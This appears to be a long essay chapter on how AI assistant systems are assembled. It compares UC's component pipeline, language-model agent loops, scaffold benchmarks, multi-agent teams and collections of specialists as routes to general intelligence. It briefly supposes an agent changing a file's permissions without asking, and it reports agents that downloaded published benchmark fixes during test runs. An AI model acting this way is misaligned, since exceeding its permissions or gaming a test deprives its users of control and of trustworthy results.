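An assistant with a thousand notes about a pharmacy will answer more questions than it did on its first day. A good manual would likewise help a new employee answer more questions without making them a better adviser. Some researchers therefore argue that retrieval hides a gap in a model's ability to learn. Similarly, Lumière's profile of a user's competence could make the system better informed about that person but no better at diagnosing problems in Excel.

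With one change, CALO's yearly test could separate the benefit of stored facts from the benefit of knowing which approaches worked. After six months of use, a pharmacy could compare three copies of its assistant: one with all its notes, one with none, and one with a reference document containing every fact from the notes, such as printer names and opening hours, but nothing about which approaches worked. Evaluators would then give all three the manual for a printer that arrived last week and test them on faults that don't appear in the notes.

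If the copy with its own notes does no better than the copy with the reference document, six months of experience has only made the assistant better informed. If the copy with notes solves more faults, or solves them with fewer questions to the pharmacist, the assistant has become better at helping. Also learning to use the new printer from fewer examples would be an even stronger result, and is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

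Notes passed a simple version of this test in one experiment. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let models keep notes while working through a series of problems. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it wrote a short program that solves such puzzles, saved it and reused it. A saved answer would not have helped with different numbers, so GPT-4o gained a method and not just information.

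However, the method is as narrow as one of CALO's procedures, because the same program solves every puzzle of that type. Requests for help vary much more. A note that worked for one jammed printer may be wrong for the next, and the assistant has to recognise the difference. The skill is also only in the notes. Without them, GPT-4o goes back to solving one puzzle in ten, whereas a person who had worked out the method would probably remember it without notes.

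## Making the parts work as one system

Seven of UC's nine components handle an ordinary question one after another, from the language analyser to the generator that puts the answer into English. Results pass forward along this chain but never back. Wilensky and colleagues listed this one-way flow first among the problems that affected UC as a whole.

### Questions that had to go back

Suppose a user asks UC, "How can I edit Joe's file?" PAGAN, the goal analyser, interprets the request literally, so KIP, the planner, looks for a way to edit that file. If Joe has protected it, KIP finds none. A human consultant would suggest copying the file and editing the copy. For UC to reach that answer, PAGAN would have to look for a further goal behind the request, such as having a changed version of the text, but KIP had no way to send the problem back to PAGAN after the plan failed.

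UC mishandled the question "What does ls -v do?" for a different reason. It replied that the option didn't exist, but the "ls" command of the time ignored options it didn't recognise, so "It lists the current directory" would also have been true. The better answer depends on why the user is asking. Someone learning the commands wants to know what the option is for, while someone debugging a program may want to know what happens when the command runs. The concretion mechanism has to choose between these senses of "do" before PAGAN works out the user's reasons.

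UC's builders avoided the difficulty by leaving out the less obvious senses. They came to suspect that the boundaries between the analyser, the concretion mechanism and the goal analyser were "somewhat artificial". They didn't yet know whether UC needed more communication between these components or a design that merged them.

The repeated question that got no answer is a stranger failure, because the user model and the component that selects the content of answers both worked correctly. The builders planned to add a rule to detect repeated questions, which would fix the fault, but nobody could have found it by testing either component alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents in current AI systems can also arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, so checking the components can't replace checking the whole system.

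### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain is usually less reliable than its parts even without such interactions. Suppose each of UC's seven steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the answer. The chance of a good answer is then

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 0.93.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If every component failed on the same questions, the chain would be right 95% of the time, as often as a single component, but it would be right only 65% of the time if no two components ever failed on the same question. The real figure would be between these two, or higher if some errors didn't affect the answer.

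Now add a checker that catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors at each step. If *p* is the error rate of a step and *n* is the number of steps, the chance of a good answer becomes

$$\bigl(1 - p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8, only 1% of the steps still contain an error, and the chance rises from 70% to 93%. Catching four errors in five therefore has the same effect as raising every component's success rate from 95% to 99%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a central agent that checks the work of several others, and it also assumes that errors are independent.

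Catching an error is often easier than correcting it. UC could detect that KIP had found no way to edit Joe's file, but running KIP again with the same goal would have produced the same failure. Feedback helps only if it reaches a component that can do something different. A checker can also reject correct work or miss the same errors as the component it checks.

### Four ways to join the parts

In a fixed sequence like UC's, the designers decide in advance when each component runs. This makes the program easy to follow and debug. But if a question needs a different order, the system can't switch to it, and the user has to wait for a programmer to change the sequence.

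Designers can also give the components a shared way of representing knowledge. UC used KODIAK, which stores concepts and the relations between them. For example, every change of state is related to an initial state and a final state. A death is a kind of state change, so it inherits both relations. PAGAN, KIP and the user model could all use such structures directly. Without a shared representation, a separate translator for every pair of UC's nine components would have meant 36 translators.

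Adopting KODIAK took a lot of work, because Wilensky's group had assembled an earlier UC largely from ready-made components and had to redesign each of them. Statements such as "most directories are not empty" were also hard to express in KODIAK, and the group never moved UC's knowledge of English into it. More importantly, a shared representation lets one component use what another has found, but it doesn't determine which component should run next. UC therefore failed on Joe's file even with KODIAK, and unforeseen cases still needed a programmer.

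A cognitive architecture goes further by fixing the memories and processes that a system uses for every task. One of the best known is Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s. Soar uses rules to propose actions and compare them, and a decision procedure picks one. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an "impasse" and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it. It works on the subgoal like any other problem, then stores the result as a new rule so that the same impasse doesn't recur.

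Soar can detect that it is stuck in a situation nobody planned for, but people usually have to supply the knowledge it needs to continue. For example, a consultant built in Soar could reach an impasse when it failed to edit Joe's file, even if no designer had foreseen that failure. It would suggest copying the file only if it had rules from which it could work out that a copy would help.

An assistant based on a language model typically joins its parts in a loop. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe it roughly as follows:

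$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, o_t)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, beginning with the user's request. The model, π, uses it to choose an action *a*, such as running a command. The environment, *E*, returns a result *o*, and the scaffold adds *a* and *o* to the history before the model chooses again.

If the assistant tries to open Joe's file for editing, it might get the error "Permission denied". That message goes into the same history as the original request, so the model can reconsider the user's goal and the plan together. It might then offer to edit a copy. Developers don't have to build a path from the planner back to the goal analyser, because the same model does both jobs.

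With this design, the model uses what it learned in training to handle most of the cases the designers didn't foresee. It can handle them badly, for example by changing the permissions on Joe's file without asking. The model can respond only to what the scaffold passes to it, so programmers still have to foresee failures in the scaffold itself.

### Is integration the missing ingredient?

UC's difficulties raise the possibility that researchers already have most of the parts of general intelligence and mainly lack a good way to join them. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as a limited number of distinct but "highly integrated" components. Voss wanted to store all acquired knowledge and skills in a single network that reorganises itself as it learns. Most other designs used loosely connected agents or fixed databases, which Voss thought often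 limited learning or created communication bottlenecks.

Ben Goertzel, Pennachin's co-author, calls a related idea "cognitive synergy". A mind has several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events, each with its own way of learning. Each learning process gets stuck on some problems, and general intelligence depends on the others being able to help. UC lacked this kind of help when KIP needed PAGAN to find another goal. Goertzel also expects much of the benefit to appear only when most of the parts are in place. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because poor results from a partial system don't count against it.

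Close integration also makes a system harder to correct. Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, shared Voss's complaint that separately built systems couldn't use what the others had learned. They wanted a shared model of basic concepts such as space, time and number, so that every teacher would benefit "from what any teacher teaches". But they wanted the model to be modular, so that people could correct one part without disturbing unrelated ones. In their demonstration, one page of readable rules did about as well as a machine-learning system at detecting which of a thousand remarks to Microsoft's assistant Cortana came from people who wanted to buy something. Language models provide the shared knowledge that Burges and colleagues hoped for, but they are not easy to correct, as the toy model with two weights shows.

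Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building human-designed structure of any kind into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover structure for themselves.

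Help systems have followed this pattern closely. UC's builders wondered how the analyser, the concretion mechanism and the goal analyser should communicate, and nobody found a good arrangement that later systems adopted. A single network trained on large amounts of text now does the work of all three. Voss planned to reach the abilities of an animal first and add language later, but the broadest current systems came from training on language.

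This history suggests that people don't have to design the integration themselves, though general intelligence may still need it. A language model mixes knowledge of grammar, printers and people's aims far more thoroughly than KODIAK did. The old kind of failure is still common where designers join separate parts by hand. For example, an assistant may have the right note saved and never retrieve it.

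### When the parts are whole agents

Some designers now use complete language-model agents as components, with one agent planning, another doing the work and a third checking it. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such systems are a foreseeable route to general AI.

In practice, many problems arise when agents have to work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study, reports that these systems often gain very little on popular benchmarks. It examined 150 records of their work in detail and identified 14 kinds of failure, then used these to label more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. Some failures came from the system's design, such as the instructions that defined each agent's role. Others occurred when agents misunderstood or ignored one another, or when the system didn't properly check the finished work. A language model labelled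 the full set, so the categories are more reliable than exact counts of each failure would be.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that resembles UC's one-way flow. In a forecasting system whose agents worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. But letting agents respond to each other didn't always help. When they criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

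Kim and colleagues tested whether a single agent would do better than a team, which a list of failures can't show. They compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent.

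Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent has access to the whole history, while a team has to compress it into messages and divide the computing budget. Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but only 4.4 in teams where a coordinator checked their work. Checking therefore helped a great deal, as expected from the arithmetic of the chain, but it didn't remove the disadvantages of dividing the work. Teams also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

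These are only tendencies. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best way to organise the agents for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. The results support starting a help system with one agent and adding others only for work that can be split into independent parts, such as searching several manuals at once.

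### One model in several scaffolds

The scaffold around a single agent is also an assembly, and researchers can measure its contribution by changing it while keeping the model fixed. Many such comparisons are weak because agents behave differently from run to run, so two scaffolds can get different scores by luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged system differed by up to 6 percentage points.

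Liu and Han therefore compared each change of scaffold with a rerun of the same scaffold. They ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real software. The agents had no internet access, because many had downloaded the published fix in early runs.

On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same system changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and changing the scaffold also changed 13%. No scaffold was best for every model, and the three scaffolds' averages over the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

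Elaborate engineering added little for strong models, as Sutton's argument would predict. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and doesn't manage long histories. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 37 of the 45 tasks, compared with 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. Neither removing Claude Code's file-editing tools nor going back to a version from a year earlier changed the result of another model, Claude Opus 5, by more than one task.

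The scaffold still mattered in some cases. With the model Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The probable cause is a limit on reply length. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code told the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could have been chance. OpenCode's designers could easily have handled this case, as UC's designers could have with Joe's file.

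*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects from tests of four models in four scaffolds, with each task run four times. On 45 software tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 63% with OpenCode and 31% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. On a test of planning with long documents, the same model scored 21% with OpenCode and 87% with Codex CLI. Luck can't plausibly explain differences this large. But another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, scored between 31% and 36% on the software tasks in all four scaffolds. In both studies, scaffolds suited some models and tasks better than others, and none was generally best.

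Zhang and colleagues also found that a system can run smoothly and achieve very little. On a test of office work that lasts several simulated days, the model Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally with Codex CLI but scored only 12 out of 100. With OpenCode, it ended 88% of runs normally and scored 70. In some runs with Codex CLI and another scaffold, the model described its next action but then took none. This can't be the main reason for the low scores, because runs without this problem in those scaffolds scored almost as badly.

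### Do better models need less scaffolding?

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results that suggest the scaffold matters less as models improve. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored anywhere from 33.6% to 53.6% on software tasks, depending on the scaffold. Versions of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, did almost as well as a much richer one.

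*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the idea directly, using questions that require an assistant to look things up, read files and reason. One of its predictions, recorded in advance, was that better models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the most capable of the Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7, instead gained the most from a more structured scaffold. The choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by as much as 28 points. The prediction held only for part of the data on easier questions.

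A likely explanation is that a model needs little support for tasks well within its ability but can still benefit from a plan or a check on harder ones. The benefit also depends on the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a scaffold that shortens old results when the window gets crowded. The scaffold helped a lot when space was tight but made little difference on two standard sets of software tasks when there was plenty of space.

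Some researchers probably overstate how much ability a perfect scaffold would unlock when they infer it from such comparisons, because running an unchanged system again also solves new problems. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 software problems, and at least one of the five solved 184. The paper describes the 37 that the best scaffold missed as problems that a better scaffold could recover. But when MiniMax M3 ran four times in the same scaffold, OpenCode, it solved 63% of Zhang and colleagues' software tasks in an average run and 82% in at least one run.

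### How much comes from the model?

An assistant needs a model to decide which file to open and a scaffold to open it, so its performance can't be split into separate contributions that add up to 100%. It is more useful to measure how much performance changes when people replace one and keep the other.

Researchers have made this comparison in several ways. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used a statistical model to separate the effects of models and scaffolds across many benchmarks, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. Liu and Han report figures from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, and *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports figures from Claw-SWE-Bench.

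| Comparison | Effect of changing the scaffold | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han: share of hard tasks with a different outcome | 13% (the same as a rerun) | 26% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*: range of effects on the score | 0.087 | 0.451 |
| Agents' Last Exam: range of scores | 4.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Claw-SWE-Bench: range of scores | 27.4 points | 29.4 points |

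Claw-SWE-Bench is the exception, which may be partly because its researchers connected each scaffold to the test well. Liu and Han report that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one, so a poor connection can waste most of a model's ability.

The ranges also depend on which models a study compares. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, less than changing the scaffold could. But the paper compared three models that performed similarly, and used only 100 tasks, so each point represents a single task. Liu and Han's models differed much more in performance. Depending on the scaffold, the weakest completed 10 to 15 of the 45 hard tasks and the strongest completed 36 to 38. Changing the scaffold changed any one model's result by at most about 6 or 7 tasks.

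For software tasks in late 2026, moving from a weak model to a strong one probably matters several times as much as moving between two well-made scaffolds, but the exceptions are large enough that this estimate isn't reliable for a particular model and task. Changing the scaffold can also change the cost without changing the score. With one of Liu and Han's models, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success.

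Developers have also moved some of the assembly into the model by training it to work with particular tools. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus did 20.5% better in its developer's own scaffold than in a general one, although this comparison used only ten scenarios. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a different approach, in which DeepSeek trained the model with many kinds of tools and message formats, and reports that performance stayed robust across eight scaffold configurations. A model trained this way has learned to use whatever the other parts return, which is part of what UC's designers had to build by hand.

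A scaffold can change how a model reaches its answers even when the scores are equal. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% of its answers from the original program's printed output and only 3% by looking at a graph. In another scaffold, it got 21% from printed output and 31% from graphs. This difference matters when conditions change, because an agent that relies on graphs will fail on different papers from one that relies on printed text.

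### Connecting a new subject

To turn UC into a consultant for the pharmacy label printer, programmers could keep the order of its components and the basic relations in KODIAK. They would have to describe labels, prescriptions and printer faults in KODIAK, and they would probably discover new questions that later components had to pass back to earlier ones. For example, a pharmacist might ask how to reprint a label that won't print because the prescription has changed. UC should then help the pharmacist make a new label, which again requires a different goal.

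With a language model, programmers can keep the loop as it is and write a tool that operates the printer. They also have to decide what the tool reports when something goes wrong. If it returns only "Error 14", the model may have to guess, whereas "Label refused: prescription changed today" lets it work out what the pharmacist needs. The hospital should then test the complete assistant several times on the same tasks, and repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model, because the existing scaffold may not suit the new model.

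## Whether a collection of specialists could amount to general intelligence

A hospital that has connected its assistant to the label printer could add specialists for the payroll software, the X-ray archive and the room bookings. Each would be narrow, but together they would cover more and more of what the staff ask about. Some researchers think a large enough collection of specialists could become general AI, even if no single program in it is general.

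### Services that cover the space of tasks

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) works out this idea in detail, describing advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Each service does a bounded task, and some do theirs by coordinating others.

Human organisations already combine specialists. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who learn their fields separately because each field depends little on the others. The managers who coordinate them need only some of what each specialist knows. Drexler points out that such organisations can do things that no individual can.

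Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, and gaps between tiles are tasks no service can do yet. Software can represent the request and each service as lists of numbers, with similar lists for related items, and pick the service whose list is closest to the request's. Online shops match customers to products in much the same way. One method Drexler cites finds the 100 nearest items among more than ten million in milliseconds, so even a very large collection of services could be searched quickly.

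The service nearest to a task may not suit it. A question about the pharmacy's label printer lies close to a service for office printers, which may give bad advice about labels. When no existing service is good enough, Drexler's system passes the task to a service that trains new ones. Slower, more expensive services that carry out AI research back up the training service. Drexler concludes that "integrated, extensible AI services constitute general artificial intelligence", even though no single agent controls the whole system.

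This conclusion holds only if the collection is extensible. If it is fixed and the hospital buys a kind of machine that none of the specialists covers, people have to build another specialist. The collection therefore fails the test of domain transfer, however many specialists it has. It also fails to match the range of human abilities, because people can learn unfamiliar jobs.

A collection of specialists that builds new specialists could count as generally intelligent, but its generality would come mainly from the services that build them. Drexler largely accepts this and equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities. In a small example, GPT-4o, a general language model, wrote a narrow program for the Game of 24.

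### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a version of the idea in which the specialists are AI agents from many developers. In its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. The agents pass each task to whichever has the best skills or tools for it. If no single agent can do the task, they break it up or work on it together.

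Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although no member can.

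But the agents in this example differ mainly in their tools. A single language model with a search tool, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report. Dividing the work can still help, as it did when Kim and colleagues tested teams of agents on financial analysis. But language models filled every role in those teams, so the result supports dividing work among general components rather than building general ability from narrow ones.

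Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They say this creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers, the components that decide which specialist gets a task. This is a plausible reason for people to build such a network, but it doesn't explain why the network would be general. Another of their premises is out of date, because when they wrote, most models' time horizons on software tasks were under three hours, far below those of the best current models. Now that one agent can do so much more alone, a network has less to add.

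There might be no clear moment at which a patchwork becomes general, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest signs to look for. The main one is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of cognitive abilities. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. Another sign would be stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information, which Tomašev and colleagues call "intelligence cores".

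To apply the main sign, evaluators would have to give each agent the same tools and computing budget as the whole network. Otherwise the network might succeed only because it had more of both. The stable groups are weaker evidence, since agents that do nothing but process invoices would form them too.

Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that includes people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow or physical tasks. They recognise that human help could otherwise make the claim trivial. For example, a pharmacist who decides which specialist system to ask and whether its answer makes sense is supplying much of the general intelligence.

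The same difficulty arises when software does the coordinating. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), Belova, Kansal and colleagues propose "societies" of small models, each an expert in one field. They expect such a society to approach the breadth of general AI as people add experts, while using much less energy than one giant model. To evaluate a new drug, a coordinating model would divide the question between a legal expert and a biochemistry expert. But the coordinator has to recognise that the question has a legal side and notice when the two answers conflict. Belova and colleagues accordingly describe the coordinator as general-purpose. A human manager can coordinate specialists without knowing everything they know, but the manager already has general intelligence.

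Two other arguments for collective intelligence also start with members that are general to some degree, so neither gives much reason to expect generality from narrow parts. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that intelligence has always been social, and notes that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. But each primate in those groups could find food, avoid predators and raise young. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses large collectives of agents as a possible route to superintelligence, but it starts with agents that have already reached human level.

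### Do specialists need less data?

Liao and colleagues, who see systems of agents as a route to general AI, offer a mathematical argument for specialists. It relies on a task's dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that the answer depends on. If 10 examples are enough to cover one quantity, covering every combination of two quantities takes 100, and of 20 quantities, 10²⁰. A learner that can ignore most of the quantities therefore needs far fewer examples.

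Suppose there are *K* kinds of task, each of dimension *d*, and a single model that treats them all as one big problem of dimension *D*. With *N* training examples in total, each specialist gets *N*/*K* of them. If we set all the constants to one, the errors are

$$E_{\text{single}} = N^{-1/D} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{specialists}} = K\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^{-1/d}$$

A system of 10 specialists of dimension 4 can be compared with a single model of dimension 20. If a million examples are split evenly among the specialists, each gets 100,000 and has an error of about 0.056, for a total error of about 0.56.

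| Training examples | Ten specialists | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The single model is slightly ahead at first, but the specialists overtake it at about 1.8 million examples, and the gap then widens. To reach an error of 0.1, the specialists need a billion examples and the single model needs 10²⁰, which is 100 billion times as many.

The point at which the specialists overtake the single model depends on two questionable choices. The theorem that Liao and colleagues start from has 2 + *D* where their comparison has *D*. Using 2 + *D* for both sides moves the crossover from 1.8 million examples to about 4 billion. The comparison also adds up the specialists' errors, which overstates their error because each request goes to only one specialist. If we average the errors instead, the specialists are well ahead in both rows of the table.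 Neither choice changes the long-run result, which depends on the specialists' problems having a much lower dimension than the single model's.

That difference arises because Liao and colleagues assume that the single model finds no structure in its data and has to learn about all 20 dimensions at once. A single model that discovered the ten kinds of task, and the four quantities that matter for each, would face the same easy problems as the specialists. Neural networks can discover some such structure. Drexler describes a translation network in which one component sends pieces of a sentence to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small subnetworks. The subnetworks began with identical designs and developed their specialities during training. Liao and colleagues count the success of such networks as support for their theory. It does support dividing the labour, but it also shows that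 a single training process can produce the division without anyone building separate specialists.

They also assume that the tasks are already separated and have nothing important in common. The specialists for the label printer and the payroll software both have to understand English, and if each trains on a tenth of the text, each has to learn English from that tenth. Liao and colleagues allow for overlap in an appendix. If we apply their correction to the example with half of each specialist's dimensions shared, the specialists' advantage at an error of 0.1 falls from a factor of 100 billion to about 1,000, and with complete overlap it disappears.

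In their main comparison, Liao and colleagues also assume that routing is nearly perfect. They analyse routing errors separately and find that a neural-network router needs about ten times as many training examples to stay equally accurate when the number of specialists grows tenfold. That seems manageable. A harder problem is that many requests have no single right specialist. When a label won't print because the prescription has changed, helping the pharmacist requires an understanding of both printers and prescriptions.

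Their formula for the best number of specialists has a further problem. It adds the specialists' error to the routing error, and they label the first of these as falling when the number of specialists grows. As they write it, the term is

$$\frac{K\,C}{N^{1/d}}$$

where *C* is a constant. With *C* = 1, *d* = 4 and 100 million examples, it equals 0.10 for 10 specialists and 0.20 for 20, so it rises. (It is lower than the 0.18 in the table because this version ignores the splitting of the data.) The term falls only if adding specialists makes each one's task simpler. If going from 10 specialists to 20 reduced the dimension from 4 to 3, it would drop to about 0.04. This may well happen when people divide a broad field into narrower ones, but the formula doesn't establish it. Without it, both terms rise with the number of specialists, and the formula gives no reason to have more than one.

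Even if every assumption holds, the theory covers only a fixed list of tasks, each with plenty of training examples. It therefore supports specialists as an efficient way to cover known work, but it doesn't show what would happen with a kind of task outside the list, which is the case that matters most for general intelligence.

### More with less

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence consists of being able to do many tasks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes having many capabilities from being intelligent, and describes a gifted mathematician as "not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". A pocket calculator has many capabilities and does arithmetic better than any person, but it can't recognize a similarity between two of its functions or adapt one of them to a new purpose.

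Krakauer and colleagues say an intelligent person does "more with less" by applying a few ideas to many problems. Their main example is the inverse square law, under which an effect becomes a quarter as strong when the distance doubles. Physicists use the same idea for gravity, electric forces and sound. A collection of specialists does "more with more", because each new ability requires another specialist.

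Krakauer and colleagues described an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set applied. People could develop the same pattern within minutes if someone explained the task in words. They wrote that nobody had shown anything equivalent in a language model. Language models can follow a new rule as soon as someone states it, but that doesn't prove that a similar change happens inside them.

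Their example of the mathematician has become harder to use against current AI. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. These systems may have found ways to do more with less in mathematics. If they haven't, a vast assemblage can do much of a mathematician's work after all. Either way, we can no longer tell from the quality of the work which kind of system produced it.

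Efficiency still matters, for much the same reason that Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. New subjects come with few examples. For example, a printer that arrived last week may have one manual and no record of past faults.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection to researchers, who tended to present each new program as a first step towards machine intelligence. He called this the "first-step fallacy" because researchers were assuming that the steps lay on a continuum ending in general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A monkey gets measurably closer to the moon with each taller tree, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees.

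In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021), who is also one of Krakauer's co-authors, lists the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions about AI. For example, people called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing. Mitchell follows Dreyfus in arguing that common sense is the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum. The expert systems of the 1980s failed in unfamiliar situations because the human experts who wrote their rules relied on everyday knowledge that they never wrote down.

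If the chess program Deep Blue does not have even a little general intelligence, merely collecting a thousand programs like it would not produce a lot. Combining specialized programs helps only if together they provide something that each lacks, such as common sense, and it is hard to see how a chess program and a payroll program would do that.

Another of Mitchell's fallacies helps explain why a collection can look more general than it is. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the parts understood. He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. UCEgo, for instance, is a set of rules and a ranking of themes, but its name suggests far more. If we renamed all nine of UC's components this way, few people would think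 the list described a mind.

However, the first-step objection shows only that early success isn't enough evidence that a route will reach its goal, and that someone who claims to be on a continuum has to explain what connects its two ends. A particular route may still succeed, just as early aeroplanes that flew for a few seconds were a first step towards crossing the Atlantic.

### How specialised are human experts?

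In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies to Krakauer and colleagues that their standard would exclude most human thinking. Kilov thinks human experts also mostly do "more with more": they learn a huge stock of patterns for one kind of work and seem flexible because they have seen so many variations. Kilov therefore proposes that general AI could be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and no unifying principles.

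Kilov's first piece of evidence is a set of experiments that the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980. Participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution without being told that the story was relevant, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the connection. In another, 35–43% found it without a hint. When the researchers told people to use the story, success rose to 76% in one experiment and 100% in another.

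Experts also do badly just outside their field. Neurologists are poor at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. Even within their field, small changes can hurt their performance. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law.

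This evidence shows that Krakauer and colleagues idealise human thinking. The inverse square law is a rare achievement, and Kilov grants that it is genuine. But the experiments with the tumour problem also count against the archipelago. After one hint, most people could use a story about soldiers to solve a medical problem. Modules with no shared representation couldn't do this, because the medical module couldn't use information in the military module. People often fail to notice a connection between two fields, but they can make it because they hold their knowledge of both in a single mind.

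Kilov also argues that if we call brittle human expertise intelligent, we should, for consistency, say the same of an artificial module that works similarly. We could accept this and call a module for diagnosing eye disease intelligent within its field. It wouldn't follow that a collection of a million such modules is *generally* intelligent, since that depends on how the collection handles problems outside every module's field.

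People deal with such problems by learning. A neurologist who is bad at diagnosing heart disease can retrain as a cardiologist, and the accountants could presumably master the new tax law in time. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) uses the example of children, saying that they have the same general intelligence as adults but less training data. It assumes this rather than demonstrating it, and children's reasoning also changes as they grow. But a child clearly has a general ability to learn before having any expertise, so general intelligence can't simply be a large stock of expertise.

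Kilov could rightly answer that retraining takes years and only adds another island of expertise to the archipelago. But the same person learns both the old and the new expertise, without anyone redesigning their brain. A collection of artificial experts has no comparable ability to learn new fields unless its designers add something like Drexler's services for developing services. That addition makes Kilov's proposal much more plausible, but the system is then no longer just a collection of experts.

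### Did language models answer the first-step objection?

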